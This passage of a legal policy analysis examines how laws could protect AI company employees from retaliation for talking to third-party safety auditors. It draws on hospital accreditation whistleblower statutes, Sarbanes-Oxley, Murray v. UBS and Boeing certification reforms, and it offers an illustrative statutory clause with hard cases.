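The word "evaluating" would also be useful in an AI law, because an engineer would not have to work out whether a visitor was an evaluator or an auditor. The hospital law also binds a company that owns or operates the facility. A similar clause for AI would prohibit a parent company from punishing an employee of its AI subsidiary.

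The statute does not require the worker to show that the hospital broke the law. In *Fahlen v. Sutter Central Valley Hospitals* (2014), the California Supreme Court found that it implicitly requires the report to concern the quality of patient care. A report that a legal procedure was unsafe could therefore qualify. An equivalent law for AI would protect an engineer who told an auditor that a safety review had been rushed. Such a report would be hard to fit into the existing AI laws.

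The California law does not give staff a right to speak privately with a private surveyor. It lets employees speak privately to an inspector only during an investigation or inspection "by the department", meaning the state health department. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 322* (2019), which dealt with inspections and employee reporting, amended the section. A vice-president could still sit in when a Californian therapist in Turner's position spoke with the Joint Commission.

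The fines are also small for a large company. A hospital can face a civil penalty of up to $25,000, and anyone who wilfully breaks the law commits a misdemeanour punishable by a further fine of up to $75,000. A lawsuit would be a bigger threat to an AI developer with revenue above $500 million, especially if a court could order it to restore an employee's shares.

### Proving retaliation in California

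California's hospital law makes retaliation somewhat easier for employees to prove. The court presumes retaliation if the managers responsible knew of a worker's report and punished the worker within 120 days of the complaint. Turner's dismissal six days after he spoke would have fallen well within that period.

The presumption is weaker than it sounds because it affects only the "burden of producing evidence". The hospital has to offer evidence of another reason, such as poor performance, which most employers can do. The presumption then no longer applies, and the employee must prove retaliation in the ordinary way.

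The 120-day time limit also seems designed for complainants, since it runs from "the filing of the grievance or complaint by the employee". Someone who only answered a surveyor's questions may not have filed anything, so it is unclear when the period would start, or whether the presumption applies at all. The law still protects this person from retaliation, but they may have to prove retaliation without the presumption.

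Even for someone who did file a complaint, 120 days may be too short to help much in an annual AI audit. If an engineer reports a problem to the auditor in March, the period ends by late July. A manager who waits until December to give her a poor review and a smaller share grant would be acting after it ended.

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, gives employees an easier test to meet but does not list private accreditors. The difference mattered in *Scheer v. The Regents of the University of California*, which the California Court of Appeal decided in 2022. Arnold Scheer, the chief administrative officer of a pathology department at UCLA, said the university had dismissed him for reporting lost and mislabelled patient specimens, among other problems. The university said he had bullied colleagues and become ineffective.

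The general law uses the same test as SB 53, so the burden of proof would shift to the university once Scheer showed that his reports contributed to his dismissal. For the hospital law, the court kept an older three-step test. The employee first presents a basic case of retaliation, the employer gives a legitimate reason for its action, and the employee must then show that the reason was a pretext or that the employer meant to retaliate.

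Scheer had enough evidence to take the hospital-law claim to trial as well. His evaluations had been excellent for years, and one of the two managers who signed the dismissal letter said in a deposition that he disagreed with part of it. Many employees will not have such a good record or such a frank manager. An AI law could combine the hospital law's wider list of who can receive reports with the general law's easier test.

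The California Supreme Court held in *Shaw v. Superior Court* (2017) that hospital workers also have no right to a jury when they sue under section 1278.5. A related claim for wrongful termination in violation of public policy can still go to a jury, according to a summary by the law firm FordHarrison, *California Supreme Court Limits Right to Jury Trial on Health Care* (2017).

### When the employer's own procedure is the punishment

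Mark Fahlen, a kidney specialist in Modesto, repeatedly clashed with nurses and reported several of them to the hospital for substandard care. In 2008 the hospital's chief operating officer contacted the medical group that employed Fahlen. The officer hoped that Fahlen would lose his temper in a meeting with the group's director, get fired and leave town, which would spare the hospital a formal review. The group did fire him. When he stayed in Modesto, the hospital moved to end his staff privileges, meaning his permission to treat patients at the hospital.

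A committee of six doctors heard evidence over 13 sessions and unanimously rejected the case for removing Fahlen. It found some of his behaviour unacceptable but thought the nursing staff were more to blame for any harm to patient care. The hospital's board overruled the committee. Fahlen then sued for retaliation, and the hospital argued that he first had to persuade a court to set aside the board's decision.

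The California Supreme Court rejected that argument. A court reviewing the board's decision would ask only whether the procedure was fair and the evidence substantial, not whether the hospital had started the process to punish him. Under the rejected argument, if he lost that review, he could never ask a court to rule on the hospital's motive, even though the statute gave him the right to.

The California Hospital Association wanted a similar hurdle in 2007, when the legislature was extending the law to doctors. It feared that a doctor facing legitimate discipline could stall the process by filing a whistleblower claim. The worry was reasonable, since hospitals must be able to remove dangerous doctors. In response, the legislature let review committees ask a court to delay a doctor's demands for evidence during a review, but it did not require doctors to win the review before suing.

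AI developers would probably raise the same objection, since they must be able to fire people who leak model weights or mishandle secrets. OpenAI said that its investigation justified firing the three safety researchers in 2026. A ban on retaliation would do little for employees in that position if a court had to accept the company's findings unless the employee overturned them. *Fahlen* suggests that a court can let a company investigate and still decide for itself why the company fired someone.

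The court did not decide whether the hospital had retaliated, or what should happen if a hospital had sound medical reasons to remove a doctor and also wanted to punish him. The case also did not test the part of the law most relevant to auditors, because Fahlen had reported to the hospital itself.

### Oregon's condition

Oregon's law explicitly covers reports to private inspectors, but it protects only nursing staff. The Oregon Legislature's *Chapter 441 — Health Care Facilities* bars hospitals from retaliating against a nurse who discloses a problem to "a manager, a private accreditation organization or a public body". The nurse must reasonably believe that the hospital broke the law or breached professional standards in a way that puts patients or the public at risk.

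However, the nurse must normally give a manager written notice and a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem before volunteering a concern to an accreditor. The nurse can skip this step if managers already know and there is an emergency, if the nurse reasonably fears physical harm, or if the disclosure is meant to provide evidence of a crime.

The notice rule lets the hospital correct a dangerous practice before the next survey, and it creates a record that managers knew about the concern, which the nurse would need to prove retaliation. But it would work badly in an AI audit, because an engineer who had to write to her manager first could not speak to the auditor in confidence. Once notified, the developer could also alter its records or tell her colleagues what to say before the auditor arrived.

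Oregon does not seem to require notice from a nurse who gives information to an accreditor that is already investigating. The notice rule refers only to the clause on disclosures, and investigations are covered in the next clause. This makes sense, because a nurse can't give written notice of an answer before hearing the question. But the investigation clause covers inquiries into possible violations of the law or of professional standards, so a hospital might argue that it does not cover a routine survey.

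Oregon's statute has a mismatch like California's. Its main ban protects people who provide information to an investigation, but the statute defines retaliation as adverse action taken "as a result of filing a complaint", which, read literally, leaves out people who only answer questions. A court would probably read the definition broadly, since otherwise the investigation clause would protect almost nobody.

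A nurse who wins can get reinstatement, lost pay and punitive damages. If the nurse had no objectively reasonable basis for suing, the nurse may have to pay the hospital's legal fees, unless the nurse drops the case promptly after discovering it has no support. Hospitals must post a notice of these rights and face a penalty of up to $500 for wilfully failing to do so.

Oregon's nurses can base a complaint on established professional standards, such as those for monitoring a patient or giving a drug. AI developers have far fewer shared standards, for example on how long to test a model for dangerous capabilities, so an AI law that copied Oregon's wording might protect fewer concerns than its drafters expected.

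### Federal protection for patient safety reports

Under a law Congress passed in 2005, hospitals can send information about mistakes and near misses to patient safety organisations, specialist bodies that analyse it and suggest improvements. The law, as published in GovInfo's *The Public Health and Welfare*, forbids a health care provider to take adverse employment action against someone who reports to one of these organisations in good faith. Adverse action includes dismissal, denial of a promotion and an adverse decision about the person's professional credentials.

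The law also protects a person who reports to the employer "with the intention of having the information reported" to the outside organisation. AI developers are likely to appoint compliance staff to collect material for auditors, and an engineer might reasonably take a concern to them. Similar wording in an AI law would protect her even if her company never passed her concern on to the auditors.

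But a patient safety organisation uses reports differently from an auditor. Congress made reports and analyses prepared for such an organisation privileged and confidential, so patients generally cannot obtain them for a lawsuit and professional bodies cannot use them for discipline. Medical records and other original documents remain available. An accreditor may not require a hospital to reveal its communications with the organisation. These rules encourage candour by limiting what anyone can do with the information. An auditor under the Illinois Act must describe material deviations in a report, so it could not offer the same assurance.

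The law makes an exception to its secrecy rules, allowing disclosure of confidential material to the extent needed for a reporter's own retaliation suit. This exception would be worth copying because, without it, a hospital could punish a nurse for a report and then use confidentiality to keep the report out of court.

Senator Chris Murphy's *Patient Safety and Whistleblower Protections Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), introduced in March 2026, would go further. It would ban retaliation against practitioners for communicating about patient safety, including to supervisors, government officials, patient safety organisations and bodies investigating another practitioner's complaint. It would presume retaliation for 180 days and allow punitive damages of up to $1 million. The House text from the same month (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has the same presumption and a closely matching list of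 recipients.

The Senate bill's list names accreditors only when they are investigating someone else's complaint. Yet a practitioner who wanted to sue a hospital for retaliation would first have to file a complaint with the Joint Commission. Most reports to accreditors should still be protected, because the word "including" suggests that the list is not exhaustive. But the Illinois AI Act has a similar omission.

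### The Joint Commission's promise

The Joint Commission also bans retaliation as a condition of accreditation. DOTmed, a medical trade publication, reports that from January 2008 hospitals had to tell staff and doctors that they could report safety concerns to the Commission without facing discipline. The rule had previously referred to hospital staff in general, and the Commission said it had always meant to include doctors. Emergency department managers reacted to the change with "a mixture of understanding and concern", according to Relias Media's *ED Accreditation Update*.

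A private rule like this is quick to introduce and can apply in every state, but the employee depends on the Commission to enforce it. The obvious sanction is to withdraw accreditation. The Commission seems unlikely to do that over one dismissal, because the hospital could lose its federal funding. The earlier version of the rule may well have been in force when Turner spoke to the surveyor, but it did not give him a claim that an Illinois court would hear.

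Interviews with the Commission are also less private than an employee might expect. The Joint Commission's *Joint Commission Notice*, posted at an Army medical facility, invites anyone with relevant information to request an interview with a surveyor "without reprisal", but adds that the Commission "will inform the organization of the request for any interview". This may help the surveyor arrange the visit, but it also alerts managers that someone wants to talk. If AI auditors promised protection from retaliation but notified the developer of each interview request, few employees would probably ask for one.

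### Aircraft, accounts and the British list

The problem is harder in aircraft manufacturing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, lets some employees of Boeing and other manufacturers do certification work on its behalf. These employees check their own employer's aircraft, and the employer still pays them. A manufacturer can therefore cut the salary of an employee who refuses to approve a design, whereas an AI developer can drop an outside auditor next year but can't cut an individual auditor's salary.

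After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. It bars supervisors at manufacturers of large aircraft from interfering with inspectors' certification work, and violators can face civil penalties. The act protects the inspectors, whereas an AI law would mainly need to protect the employees inspectors question.

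The Act also led to some of the little evidence available on what happens after a ban. An expert panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its certification unit in a way that reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate, particularly through pay and the rankings that help decide whom the company furloughs. This finding doesn't show how often managers retaliated. It suggests, though, that a ban on retaliation needs to cover small penalties that are easy to deny. At an AI company, for example, a manager could reduce an engineer's next share grant or move her to a team with less computing power.

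In accounting, the private inspector is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The PCAOB does much of what a regulator does, but under its founding statute it is not a government agency. Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects reports to federal agencies, so on a literal reading it does not cover someone who tells only the PCAOB. That person would also have trouble claiming protection under Dodd-Frank, which since *Digital Realty* has protected only people who have reported to the SEC.

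Congress created a private inspector and a whistleblower clause in the same Act but did not clearly connect them. In 2019 the House of Representatives passed a bill to reward and protect people who report to the PCAOB, but it did not become law. Audit firm employees, much like the junior auditor protected by California's AB 1405, would have been the most likely to use that protection. It would have done less for a listed company's own accountant who speaks to the company's auditor.

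Britain has a more flexible system. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, ministers can issue a list of "prescribed persons" to whom workers may report particular kinds of wrongdoing. The worker must reasonably believe that the matter falls within the listed body's remit and that the allegation is substantially true. Dismissing a worker for such a report is unfair dismissal, and an employment tribunal can award compensation without the usual cap.

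The British list has always included bodies outside government. It includes the NSPCC, a children's charity, for reports about child welfare. The original 1999 list named the Audit Commission and the auditors it appointed to check the accounts of local councils and health bodies. Some of those auditors were private accounting firms. A council employee who suspected fraud could therefore make a protected report to a private firm auditing the council, a protection very close to the one AI employees lack.

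A minister can add a body to the British list by order, without a new Act of Parliament. This would suit AI auditing, where the auditing organisations may change quickly. California could get a similar result by protecting reports to any of the developer's auditors on the state's public register of AI auditors. But the register is not due until 2029, and an employee would need to know whether a visiting auditor's firm was on it.

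### Did staff become more candid?

There is no good evidence on whether the hospital laws make people more willing to talk to accreditors. The court decisions show how judges read the California statute, but Fahlen made his reports to his hospital, and the reports in *Scheer* were about problems the plaintiff had tried to get UCLA to correct. Neither case shows that anyone told an accreditor something because the law made it safer.

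The number of lawsuits would be of little help in judging how well these laws protect employees. If there are few cases about reports to accreditors, hospitals may be obeying the law, staff may rarely report to accreditors, or people who suffer retaliation may be unable to afford to sue. A rise in cases could mean more retaliation, or more people willing to report problems and sue if they face retaliation.

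Researchers could learn more from California's history. The state's hospital law already covered nurses and other employees when the legislature added doctors in 2007, a change that would normally have taken effect on 1 January 2008. The Joint Commission's clearer promise to doctors began the same day but applied to accredited hospitals nationwide. A researcher could compare the change in doctors' reports to the Commission in California with the change in states that had only the new promise, using nurses' reports to account for other trends.

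The comparison would need the Joint Commission's records of who complained and which complaints its surveyors confirmed. It would still provide more evidence about volunteered reports than about answers to surveyors' questions, because surveyors have no record of what doctors withhold in interviews.

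## How would a duty not to retaliate be written?

The core of the duty is that a developer may not punish anyone for giving an auditor honest information. Most of the drafting work is defining who counts as an auditor, which workers and statements the duty protects, and how a court should decide why a company dismissed someone.

None of the main AI bills contains this duty, and the most detailed proposals for improving them come close but also leave it out. These proposals are from the AI Whistleblower Initiative and a think tank, the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, which published two documents in July 2026. In their drafting guide, Ganz and Koch say staff should be able to report outside the company to attorneys general, relevant agencies, law enforcement, regulators and members of Congress, all of them public authorities rather than private auditors.

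*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) proposes amendments that would extend the federal bill of the same name to employees of evaluation and auditing organisations, who may see a developer's failures first-hand but do not work for the developer. The amendments would protect an auditor who told Congress that a developer had misreported its test results, but not the engineer who told the auditor.

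Another of their amendments might help her indirectly, by protecting anyone who lawfully assists "any other covered person" in making a protected disclosure. If the auditor is a covered person and takes the engineer's account to a regulator, she has arguably assisted that disclosure. But her protection would depend on what the auditor did with the information, which she can't know when deciding whether to speak.

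Besides the Act they passed, Illinois legislators have twice put an audit requirement and whistleblower protections in the same bill without connecting them. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (HB 3506) requires an annual audit but protects only disclosures to the Attorney General. Didech's House bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, leaves protection to the state's general Whistleblower Act.

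### Which auditors?

| Definition | Whom it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors that a statute requires | Illinois's annual compliance auditors | Leaves out voluntary investigations |
| Auditors on a state register | California's registered auditors, from 2029 | Staff must check whether the firm is registered |
| Certified organisations | Bodies designated under California's SB 813 | Leaves out any evaluator that has not sought the status |
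| Anyone with a written agreement to assess safety or compliance | All of these, plus voluntary evaluators | Companies may invite fewer volunteers |

A clause limited to auditors that a statute requires would be the easiest to apply. But it would not have covered METR's voluntary investigation at OpenAI in 2026, or Tomek Korbak's conversations with METR.

Wording from Gitau and colleagues could help specify whom staff may safely talk to, though they use it to define who gets protection. It covers anyone to whom a developer has given access to "a non-public AI system or related safety-relevant information" under a written agreement. That is too broad for a list of safe recipients, because it includes a customer trying out an unreleased model. Requiring the agreement to be for assessing safety or compliance would exclude most such customers.

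The broad definition might discourage companies from voluntarily inviting evaluators. This drawback is probably small, since the duty requires nothing of a company that doesn't want to punish its staff for the visit.

Both Illinois bills call for a "reputable" third-party auditor. That is a sensible requirement when a company hires an auditor, but staff protection should not depend on it, because the company could then defend a dismissal by arguing that its own auditor was not reputable. A worker should need only a reasonable belief that the person they reported to was an auditor.

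### Which workers?

The AI laws in California and Illinois mainly protect staff who work on catastrophic risk. An auditor also needs to hear from the engineer who runs the release software or the manager who cut the testing budget, so the duty should cover all employees.

Covering contractors is more contentious. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), a study that Governor Newsom requested, notes that including them improves accountability but may require developers to set up more reporting channels and legal frameworks. This objection is weaker for audits, because the company has already hired the auditor and doesn't need to build another channel. HB 3506 goes further than most laws by counting corporate officers as employees, along with contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who work on risk.

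Former staff can tell an auditor about last year's tests, and their old employer may still control their shares or give them references. Ganz and Koch would also protect people whom the company mistakes for whistleblowers. If an auditor interviews twelve people and the report mentions a skipped test, managers may guess at the source and punish the wrong person.

Experience with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act suggests that drafters should explicitly cover subsidiaries and contractors. Two of the senators behind the Act's whistleblower section complained that narrow readings had led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, according to Gitau and colleagues. Many failed because the employee worked for a subsidiary of the listed company. Congress amended the section in 2010 to include subsidiaries, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held that it also covered contractors' employees.

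The auditor's own staff need protection from the developer as well as from their employer, since a developer could press the audit firm to remove a junior auditor it finds awkward. Gitau and colleagues would therefore define "employer" to include any entity that can influence a person's work for the developer under a written contract.

### What may they do and say?

The duty has to cover people who answer questions as well as those who volunteer a concern, as California's hospital law does. It should also say explicitly that it covers talking to auditors as part of one's job. Ganz and Koch warn that employers may argue that safety researchers who raise problems were "merely doing their job", not whistleblowing. Without an explicit rule, the employees who speak to auditors most often could have the weakest claims.

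The duty needs to limit which documents it covers. It could cover material that the auditor is entitled to see, provided the worker follows the agreed security rules. A company should not be able to treat it as theft when an engineer shows the auditor a test log that the auditor has a right to see. But a clause covering any document would also protect someone who copied a model's weights onto a memory stick for the auditor.

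Workers also need protection when they refuse to mislead an auditor. Gitau and colleagues would protect workers who refuse an order they reasonably believe would break federal law or an AI-related state law. If a manager tells an engineer to give an auditor a false date, that rule protects her refusal only if lying to the auditor is illegal, so the duty should mention such refusals explicitly.

Drafters could protect only reports of illegal conduct, also protect reports of serious danger, or protect any report relevant to the audit. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that legislators consider protecting a wider range of good-faith reports, because breaking a company's own safety policy may not be illegal.

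The federal AI bill covers dangers more narrowly, applying only when a company fails to respond to them appropriately. Gitau and colleagues want to delete that condition. They argue that it would make the whistleblower prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and would let a company defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one. The condition would be especially odd in an audit, because the auditor's job is often to judge the company's response.

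The best option is to protect anything relevant to the audit, because people answering questions don't stop to classify their answers. The protection would also widen with the audit's scope. Under Didech's bill, for instance, the auditor would check whether the developer's redactions were reasonable and whether its statements might be misleading, so staff could safely discuss both.

Most whistleblower laws require a reasonable belief. Ganz and Koch define this as what a reasonable person with similar expertise would believe in the same circumstances. They would protect a report whatever its motive, whether oral or written. This standard works well for a considered accusation, but less well for a quick answer to an unexpected question. An auditor can check an answer and must usually keep it confidential, so a mistake does less harm than it would in a newspaper. The duty could therefore protect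 every statement except those the worker knew were false or made without caring whether they were true.

### Who has to prove what?

Ganz and Koch recommend the two-step test used in Sarbanes-Oxley and California's SB 53. The employee must first show that her report probably contributed to the company's action against her, but she need not show that it was the main reason. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

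The wording of a duty not to retaliate can affect who wins a case, as a long dispute at the bank UBS shows. Trevor Murray's job there was to write independent research on mortgage-backed securities. In December 2011 and January 2012, he told a supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant his reports. UBS dismissed him about a month after the second complaint, although the supervisor had recently given him a strong review. A jury found for Murray, but a federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, threw out the verdict because the trial judge had not required him to prove "retaliatory intent", meaning something close to hostility.

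The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024). A company that treats an employee worse because of a protected report breaks the law even if nobody there bore him ill will. The same rule would help in audit cases, since a manager might like an engineer and still move her off a project because her answers had caused trouble.

In *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), the Second Circuit threw out the verdict again, with one judge dissenting. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss Murray. The Second Circuit held that the report must actually have helped to cause the dismissal. It gave the example of a company that consults a lawyer before firing a whistleblower. The report affected how the company carried out the dismissal, but may not have been a reason for it.

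Murray's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025) argued that eight other federal appeals courts use the looser definition. According to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025), the Supreme Court declined to hear the case that November. An AI law that said only "contributing factor" could therefore invite the same argument. Drafters could prevent this by requiring that the report "helped to bring about" the punishment, which is stricter than the looser definition but easy for a jury to understand.

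Drafters should also specify whose reasons count. The jurors in Murray v. UBS sent the judge a note asking whether "UBS" meant only the person who made the final decision or also people who had contributed to it. At an AI company, an executive who had never heard of an engineer might dismiss her because of a poor rating from a manager who knew she had talked to the auditor. The law should cover the manager's reasons too.

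Even the easier test requires some evidence of a link, and timing may be the only evidence the employee has. A special rule lets federal employees establish a contributing factor by showing that the official knew of the report and acted within a reasonable time afterwards. Both July documents instead recommend copying SB 497, a California law under which courts presume retaliation if the employer punishes a worker within 90 days of a protected act.

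The employer can rebut the presumption, but the draft wording in Gitau and colleagues does not specify how much evidence that takes. California's hospital law shows the danger, because its presumption disappears once the hospital offers evidence of another reason for its action. An AI law should provide that the presumption satisfies the employee's first step and that the company must then prove its case by clear and convincing evidence.

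The 90 days would also run out too early in many audits. Suppose an auditor interviews an engineer on 1 March and delivers the report on 15 May. The period ends on 30 May, only 15 days after managers first read what the auditor found. If it ran until 90 days after the report, it would end on 13 August.

### What should the employee get?

Murray's case also shows how slow a lawsuit can be. A judge ordered a full retrial in February 2026 (Jarvis, 2026, *UBS Whistleblower To Get Full Retrial On Long-Running Case*). The next month, 14 years after Murray first sued, he and UBS agreed in principle to settle (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *UBS Settles With Ex-Strategist Who Claimed to Be Whistleblower*).

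Temporary court orders that keep an AI engineer employed during her case are more useful than reinstatement at the end, because an engineer who won her job back after 14 years would return to a very different industry. Gitau and colleagues would let the authorities ask a court for such an order once they had reasonable cause to believe that the company had retaliated. Ganz and Koch would let workers request the order themselves, and would keep it in force during an appeal. Putting an engineer back on the same team may not work if trust has broken down, but a court could order the company to keep paying her and to let her shares vest.

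Employees who suffer retaliation can lose more in shares than in salary. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. The federal bill would double an employee's back pay but does not mention equity. If a court left equity out, the doubled award would be between 86 and 112 per cent of the pay she had lost, including equity, so the doubling would do little more than make up for the missing shares.

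Courts disagree about how to treat unvested shares, partly because their future value is uncertain. Gitau and colleagues would define back pay to include equity. A law could also let the court order the company to hand over the shares themselves, so nobody has to guess what they would have been worth.

An engineer on a work visa who is dismissed may have to leave the country. Gitau and colleagues would count it as retaliation if a company withdrew or declined to renew its visa petition in response to a protected report. They would also have the federal government grant the worker permission to work and a stay of removal for up to two years, renewable while the complaint was pending. Only Congress can provide for the work permission and the stay, though a state could make the company pay for the harm.

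Damages alone may not deter a company with billions in revenue. Gitau and colleagues note that a $600,000 payout would matter little to a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation; it would be 0.01 per cent of that sum. They propose civil penalties of up to 1 per cent of worldwide revenue per violation. The maximum penalty would be at least $5 million for any company large enough to need an Illinois audit.

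They also propose up to a year in prison for individuals who knowingly retaliate. The maximum would rise to five years if the victim had reported a substantial and specific danger to public health, safety or national security. Many AI safety reports would fit that description, so the higher maximum could easily apply in most cases. A large fine on the company seems a better start, because the threat of prison might make managers afraid to discipline anyone who had met an auditor.

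The worker must be able to sue, which the Illinois AI Act does not allow. The Attorney General should be able to sue as well, since some workers will not want to take on their employer. Ganz and Koch would bar companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration and would give workers at least three years to file a claim. They would also make a losing company pay the worker's legal fees, but would never make a losing worker pay the company's. Legal fees can exceed the damages. The law firm Miller Nash puts Murray's original award at $903,300, plus about $1.77 million for his lawyers' fees and costs.

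### A rule against misleading auditors

A ban on retaliation applies when a company punishes someone, so it does little if a manager tells a team to hide a skipped test from the auditor and everyone obeys.

Financial auditors have a separate protection against this. Section 303 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars a listed company's officers and directors, and people acting under their direction, from fraudulently influencing, coercing, manipulating or misleading an outside accountant in order to distort the company's accounts. Under the SEC's Rule 13b2-2, officers and directors also may not make materially false statements to the accountant or leave out facts needed to keep their statements from being misleading. The rule covers pressure on the accountant if the person applying the pressure should have known it could distort the accounts.

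Illinois already has a partial equivalent for AI. Section 10(f) of its AI Act bans large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their frameworks. The ban is not limited to public statements, so it should cover what a developer tells its auditor.

But the Illinois ban covers only statements, not pressure, and it binds the company rather than the manager who gives the order. Both of the other Illinois bills also expressly banned misleading omissions, which the Act does not mention. A manager who says that the company "tests its models" while hiding that a test is missing has probably still made a misleading statement, but one who stays silent may not have.

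An AI version of the accounting rule would forbid anyone acting for the developer from misleading, coercing or obstructing an auditor, or telling someone else to do so. It should let lawyers explain what is confidential and advise staff to answer accurately, but not let them tell staff which facts to leave out.

Gitau and colleagues propose a related rule that would forbid employers to "impede, interfere with, restrict, or discourage" protected reporting. They modelled it on SEC Rule 21F-17, which applies whether or not the company stopped anyone from reporting. If an AI law applied that rule to audits, an engineer who was threatened in a briefing before her audit interview could complain without first having to speak to the auditor and be punished for it.

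### An illustrative clause

The following wording is an illustration, not the text of any bill.

> (a) An "auditor" is a person outside the developer who has, or had within the past two years, a written agreement with the developer to assess its safety practices or its compliance with a law, a standard or its own commitments. The term includes anyone a worker reasonably believes to be an auditor.
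>
> (b) A "worker" is a current or former employee, officer, contractor or adviser of the developer or its affiliates, or a member of an auditor's staff.
>
> (c) A developer shall not punish or threaten a worker, or cause another person to do so, because the worker gave an auditor information relevant to the assessment, showed an auditor material that the auditor was entitled to see, or refused to mislead an auditor. The same applies if the developer believes that the worker has done or will do any of these things.
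>
> (d) Subsection (c) does not protect a statement if the developer proves that the worker knew it was false or did not care whether it was true.
>
> (e) The worker must show that conduct protected by subsection (c) contributed to the punishment. The court shall presume that it did if the developer acted within 90 days after that conduct or after the auditor delivered its report, whichever is later.
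>
> (f) The developer is then liable unless it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have treated the worker the same way if it had learned the same facts about the worker's performance and conduct from another source.
>
> (g) No person acting for a developer shall mislead, coerce or obstruct an auditor, or instruct another person to do so.
>
> (h) A worker may sue for temporary relief, reinstatement, twice the pay and equity lost, and legal costs. The Attorney General may sue for the same relief and for a civil penalty.

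### Hard cases

Suppose an engineer tells the auditor that nobody tested a model for its ability to help make weapons, when another team had tested it. The clause protects her if she made an honest mistake, but not if she invented the story to hurt a rival. The company has to prove that she lied, because otherwise it could call any unwelcome answer false and make her prove it was true. The company's own investigation would be evidence, but the court would reach its own conclusion.

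In another case, the auditor signs the report in April, and an engineer writes to the auditor in June to say that part of it is wrong. She needs protection because the auditor may have to correct the report and may audit the developer again the next year. The two-year limit in subsection (a) covers her. Without it, a developer could argue that the firm stopped being its auditor when the contract ended.

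Suppose someone who has no agreement with the developer emails staff, calls himself an independent AI auditor and asks for test results. An engineer who knows he has no agreement gets no protection for replying. If he has forged a letter of appointment, an engineer might reasonably believe him, and subsection (a) protects her from punishment for talking to him. It doesn't protect her for sending him the results, because he wasn't entitled to see them. The developer can prevent most such mistakes by keeping a list of its current auditors where all staff can find it.

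An employee who reports her own misconduct is a harder case. Suppose a company dismisses an engineer after she admits to the auditor that she changed the date on the minutes of a safety review. The company would never have known otherwise, so she could argue that it would not have dismissed her without her report. She might win on a literal reading of the Sarbanes-Oxley test, and any employee could then escape discipline by confessing to an auditor.

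The Supreme Court described the test differently in *Murray*, asking how the employer would have treated "an otherwise identical employee" who had made no report. That employee would also have changed the minutes. Subsection (f) makes this explicit by basing the test on what the company would have done if it had learned of the change from another source. If the company normally gave a warning for altered records, it could not dismiss her. The rule is fair, but it will deter some people from reporting, and auditors may have to learn about altered records from someone else.

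The last case is a dismissal that the company had already planned. Say the company puts an engineer on a redundancy list on 1 March, she speaks to the auditor on 10 March, and she loses her job on 24 March with 40 colleagues. The court presumes retaliation, but a reliably dated list with her name on it should rebut the presumption. If the list only marked her as a possible cut, the company would have to explain why it chose her. Such evidence might have settled why Lehman dismissed Matthew Lee.

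### Cost, weak claims and scripted interviews

The clause would make it riskier for companies to discipline people the auditor had interviewed. To estimate roughly how often the presumption would matter, suppose an auditor interviews 50 people on 1 March and reports on 15 May, so the presumption lasts about 165 days. If 10 per cent of staff receive a poor review, a demotion or a dismissal in an ordinary year, about two of the 50 would receive one in that period for reasons unrelated to the audit. The company would need good records for those two decisions, which is a modest burden for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

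Some employees would still bring weak claims. An engineer who expects to lose her job could ask to see the auditor so she could later call the dismissal retaliation. UBS and its supporters warned more broadly that innocent employers would be liable for ordinary staffing decisions. The Supreme Court replied that an employer can defend itself by showing that it would have taken the same action anyway, and that Congress had deliberately given employers less protection than they have under other laws.

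That reply is weaker for an innocent company that keeps poor records, because it would have difficulty producing clear and convincing evidence after the fact. The rule on legal fees could discourage the worst claims. Ganz and Koch would never make a worker pay the company's fees, but Oregon's law for nurses makes an exception for suits with no objectively reasonable basis. An AI law could adopt that exception without deterring many people with honest claims.

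Scripted interviews are a more serious problem. A company that can't punish people for what they tell an auditor has more reason to control whom the auditor meets. Without threatening anybody, it could offer loyal managers for interviews, rehearse their answers and send a lawyer to sit with them. Subsection (g) would forbid false answers and orders to hide facts, but a court might not treat a careful choice of witnesses as obstruction.

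To prevent that, the audit law would have to let the auditor choose whom to interview and hold the interviews without managers or company lawyers present. If Illinois added only a ban on retaliation, a developer could still keep those interviews from happening.

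## How would trade secrets and the employee's identity be protected?

A ban on retaliation would bar a developer from firing an engineer for what she tells an auditor, but the developer might still sue her for revealing trade secrets. She may also want to hide her identity from the company, because even a successful retaliation case could take years. Her protection against being sued or identified changes as her report goes to the auditor and then, perhaps, to the government.

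### Telling the auditor

AI engineers normally sign a non-disclosure agreement, a contract not to reveal the developer's confidential information. The developer can sue an engineer who breaks it. If the information is valuable because competitors don't have it, the developer can also sue under federal or state trade secret law. A developer's methods for testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon could easily qualify as trade secrets.

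Congress made an exception for whistleblowers in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. Section 1833(b) of Title 18 (Government Publishing Office, *Exceptions to prohibitions*) gives people immunity from trade secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to an attorney or, directly or indirectly, to a federal, state or local official, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Contractors and consultants count as employees for this purpose, and a whistleblower who sues over retaliation can use the secret in court if she files it under seal.

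This list leaves out auditors too. An engineer who describes a testing method to the Attorney General to report a violation is immune, but would need another defence for giving the auditor the same description.

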